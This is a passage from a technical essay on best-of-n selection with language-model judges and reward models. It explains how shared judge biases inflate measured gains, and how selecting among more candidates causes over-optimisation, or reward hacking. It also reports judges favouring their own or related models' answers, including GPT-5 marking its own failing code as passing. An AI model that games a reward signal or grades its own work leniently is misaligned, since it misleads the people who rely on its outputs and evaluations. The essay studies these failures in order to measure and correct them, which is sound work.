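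$$S = Q + B + E, \qquad V = Q + B + F$$

Here are four answers to the pancake question, scored this way:

| Candidate | Quality Q | Shared bonus B | Noise E | Selecting score S | Noise F | Evaluating score V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | +1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | +1 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The selecting judge picks candidate 2. Its quality is 6 and the average is 5.5, so the true gain over a random candidate is 0.5 points. The evaluating judge gives it 8 against an average of 6.5, so an experimenter would conclude that the gain was 1.5 points, three times its true size.

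If the four components are independent and normally distributed, the average gains from n candidates are

$$\text{true gain} = \frac{m_n\,\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_S}, \qquad \text{measured gain} = \frac{m_n\,(\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_B^2)}{\sigma_S}$$

where $m_n$ is again the expected maximum of n standard normals, and each σ is the standard deviation of that quantity among candidates for the same prompt. The measured gain is too large by a factor of $1 + \sigma_B^2/\sigma_Q^2$. If the bonus varies half as much as quality does, the gain looks 25% larger than it is. If they vary equally, it looks twice as large.

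Noise can't produce a false gain on average. The selecting judge's noise shrinks both gains in the same proportion, and the evaluating judge's noise averages out over many prompts. The shared bonus remains however many prompts are added, so more prompts only narrow the interval around the wrong number. A random-selection control doesn't remove the false part of the gain either, because selection produces it.

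In the worst case, all the candidates are equally good, so the true gain is zero. Two judges whose scores correlate at 0.5 because of the shared bonus would still produce a 78% win rate over a fresh sample at n = 30. A correlation of 0.29 would be enough to produce the best M-Prometheus judge's 66.4% win rate. We can't tell from the win rate alone how much of such a correlation comes from quality.

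An evaluating judge inflates the gain when it makes the same errors as the selecting judge on the same candidates. Even strong biases in the evaluating judge do not inflate the gain if they are unrelated to the selecting judge's.

### The first human check

The first clear demonstration came from *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*. Fernandes and colleagues selected translations with COMET-QE, a learned metric that needs no human reference translation, and scored them with COMET, a similar model that uses one. They suspected that selection might exploit flaws common to both metrics, so they also had people evaluate the translations.

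Professional translators rated 300 sentences per language pair from 1 to 5, seeing the competing translations side by side in random order. For the two larger models, linguists also marked every error. Their score subtracts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one, scaled so that higher is better. These are the results for English to Russian:

| Selection method | COMET | BLEURT | Human rating | Expert score | Critical errors |
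|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (beam search) | 0.536 | 0.695 | 3.62 | 79.8 | 49 |
| COMET-QE alone | 0.621 | 0.713 | 3.25 | 76.3 | 80 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with COMET | 0.624 | 0.709 | 3.66 | 83.7 | 40 |
| Tuned combination of metrics | 0.644 | 0.724 | 3.65 | 86.0 | 45 |
| Tuned combination, then minimum Bayes risk | 0.674 | 0.724 | 3.72 | 86.8 | 45 |

Selection by COMET-QE raised COMET scores considerably but made the translations worse. The tuned combination used four metrics and the translation model's own probability, weighted to maximise COMET. Selecting candidates with this combination and then applying minimum Bayes risk decoding gave the best translations by both human measures, with about half as many wrong word choices as beam search.

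COMET scores didn't reliably show whether quality-aware decoding had improved the translations. Selection by COMET-QE alone and minimum Bayes risk decoding had almost the same COMET score, but on the expert score COMET-QE selection was 3.5 points below beam search and minimum Bayes risk decoding was 3.9 points above it. BLEURT, another learned metric, ranked the two in the wrong order. On all four datasets, COMET-QE selection raised COMET and lowered the average human rating, though in one case by only 0.01. For English to German with the larger model, even the method that did best on Russian raised COMET from 0.580 to 0.642 while the expert score fell from 95.7 to 95.4.

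The combination probably did better because a translation that exploits a quirk of one metric still has to satisfy the others.

### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* calls this problem metric interference. It occurs when a system's outputs are evaluated with the same metric that influenced them, or with a related one. The influence can be indirect, as when developers use a metric to choose training data, or direct, as when the system uses a metric to select its outputs.

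Indirect interference was fairly mild. The researchers trained small models, each on 80,000 translations selected from 10 million either at random or by one of three metrics. Metrics tended to give higher scores to models trained on data they had selected, but they mostly agreed on which models beat the one trained on randomly selected data.

Interference was stronger when the same metric both selected and evaluated the translations. A translation model with 7 billion parameters generated 20 candidates per sentence, and minimum Bayes risk decoding picked one. In English to Chinese, selecting with COMET raised the COMET score to 88.4, from 87.2 with greedy decoding. But BLEURT fell slightly, and chrF, which counts overlapping character sequences, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Selecting with BLEURT instead raised BLEURT and lowered COMET.

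To see what an ordinary improvement looks like, the researchers compared greedy translations from the 7-billion-parameter model with those from a 70-billion-parameter one. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of sentences. When the improvement came from COMET selection instead, they agreed on about 63%, and in many of the remaining sentences COMET improved but chrF did not. Where chrF hadn't changed, COMET was almost 2 points higher on average. Between two ordinary systems, a gap of that size would predict that people prefer the higher-scoring one 95% of the time. The same distortion appeared when the researchers compared COMET with human scores.

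Language-model judges had the same problem. The next table shows results for Chinese-to-English translation with Prometheus 2 7B and InstructScore, a language model that lists translation errors. InstructScore's scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Selected by | chrF | COMET | Prometheus | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 49.8 | 81.6 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| COMET | 48.9 | 82.3 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
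| Prometheus | 47.0 | 80.8 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| InstructScore | 47.2 | 81.0 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Prometheus scored its own selections 0.52 points higher than the greedy translations, but InstructScore's selections only 0.12 points higher. Each judge rated the other's selections above the greedy translations, while COMET and chrF rated them below. An experimenter who used one judge to select and the other to evaluate would have reported a small improvement. Nobody rated these translations by hand, so the judges may have been right, but the experiment gives no reason to trust them over COMET.

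### Changing the metric, or correcting it

The usual precaution is to select with one metric and evaluate with another. For example, in *Quality-Aware Decoding*, Koneru, Huck and colleagues (2025) reranked translations with XCOMET-XL. To avoid favouring any single metric, they evaluated the results with both MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of XCOMET-XL.

Using different judges for selection and evaluation helps less than one would hope. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, selecting by BLEURT distorted COMET's scores in much the same way as selecting by COMET did, but less strongly. Learned translation metrics have similar architectures and training data, and BLEURT's and COMET's scores for single sentences had a correlation of 0.75.

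In a 2024 translation competition, one entry, Tower-v2, used COMET to select its output. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. The researchers measured how well each metric reproduced the human comparisons between this entry and the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. COMET scored 0.828 even though it had also selected the entry's output. Three other learned metrics scored between 0.820 and 0.822, so switching to one of them gained nothing. The metric least related to COMET, chrF, scored only 0.596, which shows that an independent metric can still be bad at judging translations.

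The proposed correction, MintAdjust, estimates what the COMET scores would have been without selection for COMET. It trains a random forest, a standard prediction method, to predict COMET scores from four other metrics, using translations that COMET didn't select. The forest's predictions for the selected translations then replace their real COMET scores.

MintAdjust improved only slightly on uncorrected COMET, scoring 0.8278 against 0.8277 over all comparisons and 0.685 against 0.678 over comparisons with the strongest systems. A version that used only metrics with access to a human translation, and learned from every other system in the competition, reached 0.866, but it was the best of many variants tried on the same data. The method can remove an error that only COMET makes, but not one that all the metrics share, because the prediction then contains the same error.

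### Judges that favour their own family

Language-model judges may also share errors because many of them are related. The best-known symptom is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers and found that strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But when Qwen2.5-72B got a mathematics problem wrong and a competing model got it right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time.

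A model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise anyone's wrong solution, so that figure doesn't prove favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. On reading-comprehension questions, Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own wrong answers with an average probability of 30%, but it favoured other models' wrong answers even more. Gemma-2-9B still gave its own inferior answers on AlpacaEval a 23-point advantage.

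The preference often extends to other models in the judge's family. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four. Each judge favoured its own family's answers more than the other three judges did, by margins ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Controlling for human verdicts on the same answers didn't reduce the effect. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found modest leniency of the same kind in Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The preference isn't universal, though. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own.

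A judge's preference for a particular generator's writing should mostly cancel in best-of-n selection. When all n candidates come from that generator, they all get the same bonus, so it can't change which one wins. An evaluating judge with the same preference also scores the selected and greedy answers higher alike. The preference can still distort the results if whatever causes it also varies from one candidate to the next.

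One probable cause of the family effect, how predictable the text is to the judge, does vary between candidates. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, judges assigned average token probabilities about twice as high to text from their own family as to other text, and accounting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. If judges give predictable text higher scores, a Llama judge will tend to select the candidates most predictable to a Llama model, and a second Llama judge will score those candidates higher too. Nobody has measured this in best-of-n selection, but it is a good reason not to take both judges from one family.

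### Preferences that pass through training data

Judges can also be related through their training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same base model on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama-3.3-70B. These three teacher models then judged the resulting students in pairs. The leakage score is the percentage by which a teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the pair's two teachers' win rates for that student.

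| Relation between the data's author and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These scores are for students of GPT-4o and Gemini. There was almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect depends on the pair of models.

The teachers could not recognise their own students' answers better than chance, but a small text classifier could identify the student 82% of the time. Much of the preference seems to come from style. In a later test of GPT and Gemini students, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising their formatting cut it to 9.8%. Changing the wording reduced it less.

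Li and colleagues studied student models that write answers, but judges are often trained on another model's output too. Prometheus 2 learned to score answers from training data written by GPT-4. Wu and colleagues selected answers with Prometheus 2 and evaluated them with GPT-4o, a model related to GPT-4. Some of their gain may therefore reflect preferences that Prometheus 2 learned from GPT-4 and that GPT-4o shares.

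Unrelated judges can also share simple preferences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of the four judges it studied, all but Skywork, preferred longer answers. Length correction can address only that preference.

### Could both judges simply be right?

Two judges may agree because they both recognise good answers, so agreement alone doesn't show that they share errors. The useful evidence is how often both judges get the same question wrong when the correct answer is known.

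Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly judges' errors correlate on pairs of answers from RewardBench. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Across all six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

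These figures support the reply up to a point. Two judges that are each right 92% of the time, with independent errors, would be wrong in fewer than 1% of the cases where they agree. With an error correlation of 0.56, they would be wrong in about 5% of those cases, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks, though still usually right.

Larger panels don't remove the problem. If n judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they carry about as much information as

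$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain and colleagues calculated 3.5 for a panel of ten judges, made by prompting five small open models in two different ways, and 1.4 for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven families amounted to 2.2 effective votes when judging whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Question difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, accounted for only 7% to 14% of the shortfall. However, the study treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the judges' shared errors may have been defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

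The reply is weaker for best-of-n selection than for these tests, because candidates from one generator often differ less in quality than benchmark pairs do. In the shared-bias model, a smaller $\sigma_Q$ makes a larger share of the gain false. Selection also favours candidates whose scores are too high, so shared errors should be more common among the selected candidates than among ordinary answers. In the Russian experiment, COMET-QE, COMET and BLEURT all scored the selected translations higher, but human raters found them worse.

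### What makes an evaluation independent

The easiest step is to choose an evaluating judge from a different model family, as the M-Prometheus experiment did when it used a Llama model to evaluate judges built on Qwen. This should reduce family preference, but the results for GPT, Claude and Grok show that judges from different families can still share errors.

In Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors were less correlated between judges of different capability than between judges from different companies. The correlation between the errors of leading models and small open models was only 0.07. But the small models were right on only 66% of pairs, so replacing a leading judge with a small one reduces shared bias but adds noise. Evaluating with both is more informative. If the gain disappears with the second judge, the experimenter needs to find out which judge is wrong.

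The evaluating judge should differ from the selecting judge in training data as well as in name. The experimenter should check which models wrote the answers, scores and feedback that the selecting judge was trained on, and avoid evaluating with those models or closely related ones. Developers often don't disclose this, so for many judges the experimenter can't be certain.

Answers that a program can check are safer, because confident prose doesn't affect whether a unit test passes. In JETTS, selection helped on AlpacaEval but not on IFEval, the dataset that a program checks. The program has to do the checking itself, because a language model can still be biased when it applies an objective checklist. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether code passed specific tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to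 mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. These errors were rare, since GPT-5 was right on 97% of all the tests. On the instruction checks of IFEval, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

For a condolence letter or a travel plan, the remaining option is human ratings, which needn't cover the whole experiment. People can compare the selected and baseline answers on a few hundred prompts to check whether the evaluating judge's gain is about the right size. The translators in the 2022 study rated about 50 sentences an hour and were paid 18 to 20 dollars an hour. At that rate, rating the 300 Russian sentences that exposed the false gain took about six hours and cost roughly 120 dollars.

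## What happens when n grows

A bias that two judges share inflates the measured gain at any n. Raising n can also make the answers themselves worse, because the more candidates a judge scores, the more likely it is that the top score belongs to one it has overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

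### One type of answer that the judge overrates

Suppose 1% of a generator's answers to the pancake question recommend stirring two tablespoons of baking soda into the milk, with a lot of convincing chemistry. The pancakes would be inedible, but the judge scores these answers above all others. Best-of-n then returns one whenever the candidates include at least one, which happens with probability

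$$P = 1 - 0.99^n$$

Suppose the quality of the other answers has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the judge's within-prompt correlation among them is 0.5. Suppose also that a baking soda answer is 20 points worse than their average. The gains below are relative to that average.

| n | Chance of returning the bad type | Gain if the bad type didn't exist | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 5.1 | 4.2 |
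| 9 | 8.6% | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| 30 | 26.0% | 10.2 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 95.1% | 14.4 | −18.3 |

Quality peaks at n = 9, while the judge's top score keeps rising throughout this range. By n = 30 the bad type has erased more than three quarters of the gain in quality, and at n = 300 the user almost always gets the baking soda.

This flaw would hardly affect the judge's accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs, because only about 2% of random pairs contain a baking soda answer. An experimenter is much more likely to find it by reading the judge's picks. If the flaw is equally common on other prompts, 100 random answers contain one bad answer on average, while the judge's picks from 100 sets of 30 candidates contain about 26.

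Coarse scores give some protection. If the judge gives a 5 to the baking soda answers and to another 39% of candidates, the experimenter picks at random among the 5s, and the chance of returning the bad type can't exceed 1 in 40 at any n. Averaging over the score probabilities would recover the gain lost to ties, but it could also remove this protection.

### Noise that only flattens the curve

Ordinary noise in the judge's scores doesn't make the selected candidate worse as n grows. Suppose each score is the sum of a candidate's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Between n = 4 and n = 300, the selected candidate's expected lead in score over the average candidate grows from 1.46 to 4.07 standard deviations of quality. On average, half of that lead is real and half is error, so its lead in quality and the judge's overestimate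 both grow from 0.73 to 2.04.

Whether a very high score is good evidence of quality depends on how rare very large errors are. Suppose two candidates both score 10, but one has a true quality of 1 and the other of 0. The first has an error of 9 and the second an error of 10. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as one of 10, so a very high score is strong evidence of quality. If they follow a Laplace distribution of scale 1, whose tails shrink more slowly, the ratio is 2.7 at any high score. With a heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the ratio is 1.5 at a score of 10 and only 1.04 at a score of 100, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality.

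*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n when quality has an upper limit and the judge's errors don't depend on quality. It proves that as n grows, the quality of the selected candidate approaches the limit if the errors are normal, levels off below it if they are Laplace, and returns to that of a random candidate if they are heavy-tailed. In simulations up to n = 512, quality peaked and then fell for the four heaviest-tailed distributions at every level of judge accuracy. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512, although under the theory it must eventually fall. Quality that rises throughout the tested range may therefore still fall at larger n.

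Selection can do worse than a random pick if the judge's errors are largest on the worst answers, as in the baking soda example. This can happen with normal errors too. In one simulation where quality fell, the judge's ranking accuracy was still 83%.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes selection among answers that are either right or wrong as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one candidate to two helps if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, but this pairwise accuracy determines only that first step. At large n, the effect depends on which group has more extreme scores.

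If both groups have normal scores, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.3 respectively, the highest-scoring wrong answer tends to overtake the highest-scoring correct one at about 260 candidates. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, this happens at about 7. A small change in the spread of the scores can therefore make a safe n harmful.

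As n grows, true quality can change direction more than once. Gui, Shao and colleagues show that it can do so as often as average quality does along the judge's ranking, so Khalaf and colleagues' claim that it changes direction at most once is too strong. Suppose answers are right if the judge ranks them between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n is then right 61% of the time at n = 3, 7% at n = 30 and 99% at n = 5,000. Quality can therefore rise again after its first drop, though few people would sample thousands of answers.

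### The over-optimisation curve of 2022

When heavy selection lowers true quality, researchers call it over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of it for language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The smaller models then selected answers, and the gold model scored the selections.

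They measured the distance d from the original model as the square root of the KL divergence, computed from n with the standard formula. The gold score of the selected answers followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α measures how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and β measures how quickly over-optimisation cancels the improvement. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

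Distance grows very slowly with n, from 1.56 at n = 30 to 2.43 at n = 1,000 and 3.16 at n = 60,000. A modest change in β therefore changes the best n greatly. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the peak is at about 43 candidates. Lowering β to 0.2 moves the peak to about 1,400.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, and both coefficients changed smoothly with size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak score for a given size. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

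Gao and colleagues attribute α partly to ordinary noise, and β mostly to answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. The gold model is only a stand-in, so the experiment doesn't measure any errors that the gold model shares with the models trained on its labels.

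*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tests the effect of training data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gain for each amount of data. This peak gain grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about four fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000. For the smallest reward model, the curve had an R² of 0.992, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), so the slow growth is better established than the square-root form. The paper's theory also implies that the allowed divergence should grow only with the logarithm of M, and more selection than the data can support risks over-optimisation.

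### Why one number can't do two jobs

A larger n makes it more likely that the candidates include a good answer, but it also gives the judge's errors more chances to decide the result. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, express this trade-off as a bound. They compare best-of-n with a target distribution of good answers and measure how well the generator covers it:

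$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here π is the generator and π* is the target. If 5% of the generator's answers are correct and the target produces only those answers, in the same relative proportions, C is 20. A large C means that the generator rarely produces good answers.

Write ε² for the judge's average squared error on ordinary answers. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and n large enough compared with C, the shortfall of best-of-n from the target is at most about

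$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out constant factors. The first term falls with n because good answers become easier to find. The second grows because selection can make an answer up to n times as likely, and so can multiply the average squared error by n. An error that is negligible over all answers, such as a fondness for baking soda in 1% of them, can therefore dominate the selected ones.

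At the best n, the bound shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, apart from logarithms, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better in general. The theoretical limit for any method is proportional to ε. Reducing the judge's error to an eighth would therefore reduce the limit to an eighth, but the guarantee for best-of-n only to a quarter. The gap closes if no answer is much more likely under the target than under the generator. That condition holds when answers are either right or wrong, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n may be good enough there. Sriraman and Block reached a similarly favourable result for win rates.

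### How often quality falls in practice

Gui, Shao and colleagues looked for drops in accuracy as n grew in the PPE collection, which has 32 candidates per prompt. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, drops were rare and all in programming. The researchers also tested four reward models on two sets of mathematics problems, with 256 answers per problem, and found no clear drop when the models saw both question and answer. When they hid the question on one of the sets, accuracy with one reward model peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 6 percentage points by n = 256.

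In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found much larger falls. They sampled up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used OASST, a small reward model, to select among them. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Judge quality probably explains much of the difference. Huang and colleagues compared four reward models on GSM8K at n = 8,192, with Phi-3-Mini as the generator. Selection with OASST, which has 1.4 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to unselected answers, while selection with the largest reward model, which has 7 billion, raised it by 13.1%. With a competent judge and a few dozen candidates, answer quality therefore seems more likely to rise and then level off than to fall. The risk of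 a fall is greater with a weak judge, an unfamiliar kind of task or hundreds of candidates.

### Sixteen programs per problem

Those experiments used reward models. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested language-model judges on code. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and then judged them. As the judge, it was given the problem and the program but not the unit tests, which Zhou ran separately to find out which programs worked.

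Zhou measured the gap between the share of selected programs that the judge approved and the share that passed the tests. The gap grew from 20 percentage points with one candidate per problem to 58.8 points (95% interval 50.6 to 66.9) with 16. The pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%, so judge approval must have risen from about 47% to about 88%.

The selecting judge's approval rose, but true quality barely improved. Part of the rise is automatic, because sixteen attempts give the judge more chances to approve a program, even when all sixteen are wrong.

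Other judges then scored the same programs, in some cases with both a strict and a more lenient instruction. A negative gap means the judge approved fewer of the selected programs than passed the tests.

| Judge | Gap at n = 16, strict | Gap at n = 16, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | not given |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | not given |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.522 | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.106 | 0.722 |
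| Ministral-3-8B | −0.094 | 0.155 |

The Llama judge rejected nearly all the programs under the strict instruction and accepted nearly all the same programs under the other. It could hardly tell working programs from broken ones in either case, so its small gap under the strict instruction doesn't make it a good selector. The gap measures leniency as well as poor selection, so an experimenter should also look at the pass rate of the selected programs.

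Zhou also had judges commit to their own solution before assessing the candidate. This reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 0.378 to 0.227, and Qwen3-14B had a similar gap of 0.225. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637. Most of the small model's own solutions were wrong, so it was usually comparing candidates against a wrong solution. Requiring a complete, runnable solution gave the same pattern.

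The method takes a lot of compute, since Zhou allowed up to 24,576 tokens for each solution. It is also unclear why a judge that can solve the problem shouldn't simply supply the answer. And the method has no obvious equivalent for a task like writing a condolence letter, where two good answers may have little in common.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to use a smaller n, which also saves compute. However, this loses some of the gain when the judge is good, and choosing n well requires some reliable quality labels. Gui, Shao and colleagues used half of their labelled data to check whether the top-scoring candidates were worse than average, and limited n where they were. On the other half, this check predicted where a limit would help about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs no labels. It fits two normal curves to the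 scores, treats the higher-scoring one as the correct answers, and stops near the estimated $n^\star$. The rule would fail in the baking soda example, where the highest-scoring group is the bad one.

Softened selection keeps all n candidates but doesn't always return the top one. It picks candidate i with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is its score. A large λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 a random pick. In the first pancake example, with scores of 4, 2, 5 and 3, λ = 1 would return the lemon juice answer 64% of the time and the useless advice about ordinary milk 3% of the time. The user thus sometimes gets a worse answer even when the judge is right. Khalaf and colleagues built a test in which the judge's ranking was wrong only for the top 5% of answers. From about n = 50, softened selection with the best λ achieved roughly 10% more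 true reward than best-of-n. Finding that λ takes a sample of true scores, and when the judge was wrong throughout, the best setting was 0.

Huang and colleagues' method also spreads the choice over several high-scoring answers and limits how much more likely any answer can become. Its guarantee doesn't worsen as n grows. With the OASST reward model on GSM8K, it turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, but with the two best reward models it did no better than best-of-n. The comparison favours their method, because the researchers tuned its setting while leaving n fixed at 8,192.

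A judge is least reliable on text unlike its training data, so Yu and colleagues penalise unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. A large prediction error marks an answer as unusual, and they subtract a multiple of that error from the answer's score. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was a long solution that halved the wrong number in a problem about laundry. The penalty moved it to 996th place.

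At n = 512, the penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard it raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, but the penalty alone, without the reward model, reached 22.1%, so the reward model's scores made selection worse there. The method needs sample answers to train on and some extra computing for each candidate, but no quality labels. It also penalises good answers that are unusual, which matters little for school mathematics in a fixed format and more for a travel plan.

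An ensemble of judges helps when the judges overrate different answers. On wrong programs from the same generator, Zhou found that three judges had false approval rates of 45%, 60% and 26%. All three approved the same 16% of the wrong programs, which is fewer than any one judge approved but 2.4 times as many as independent errors would produce. An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for judging, and requiring unanimity also rejects more working programs.

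The last option is to return nothing unless a candidate reaches a minimum score, although the user may then have to wait for a person to answer. The threshold also has to depend on n. If 1% of unacceptable answers score above it, a prompt with only unacceptable candidates produces a false acceptance 1% of the time at n = 1 and 26% at n = 30. Rho and Lee found that such failures more than doubled in ordinary best-of-n between n = 1 and n = 32. No threshold on the judge's own score would stop the baking soda answers, because they score higher than anything else.

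### Reading a curve with two lines

A plot of gain against n should have one line for the selecting judge's score and another for an independent measure, such as unit tests or human ratings. The selecting judge's line rises by construction, since the highest of 30 scores is on average at least as high as the highest of four. It would rise even if the scores were random, so its rise is not evidence that the answers improved.

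The two lines usually move apart as n grows, and this alone is no reason to reduce n. With normally distributed errors, the gap keeps growing even while the answers get better. The choice of n depends on the direction of the independent line. If it rises and levels off, candidates beyond that point waste money but do no harm. If it is flat from the start, either the judge can't tell the candidates apart or they hardly differ. If it peaks and falls, the best n is near the peak.

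The independent line should start at n = 1, where the output is a random candidate, so that the curve includes the random-selection control that many experiments lack.

Drawing new candidates for every n would be wasteful. Gao and colleagues instead averaged over all possible subsets of one large pool. If the pool has N candidates, ordered from the lowest score to the highest without ties, the candidate in place i is the top scorer in a share

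$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

of all subsets of size n. The sum of $w_i$ times each candidate's true quality estimates the result of best-of-n. At n = N, the estimate depends on a single candidate per prompt, so the right-hand end of the curve is the noisiest. A small drop there may be chance, and the highest point of a noisy curve tends to overstate the true peak. An experimenter should choose n on one set of prompts and measure the gain on another.

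If the independent measure is a second judge that shares some of the first judge's biases, its scores may keep rising with n after true quality has begun to fall. In that case, human raters should check the outputs selected at the largest n, where shared errors have had the most chances to determine the selection.

M-Prometheus reports results for each judge only at n = 30. By then, results may have been past their peak for some judges and still improving for others, so the same experiment at n = 4 could have ranked the judges differently.
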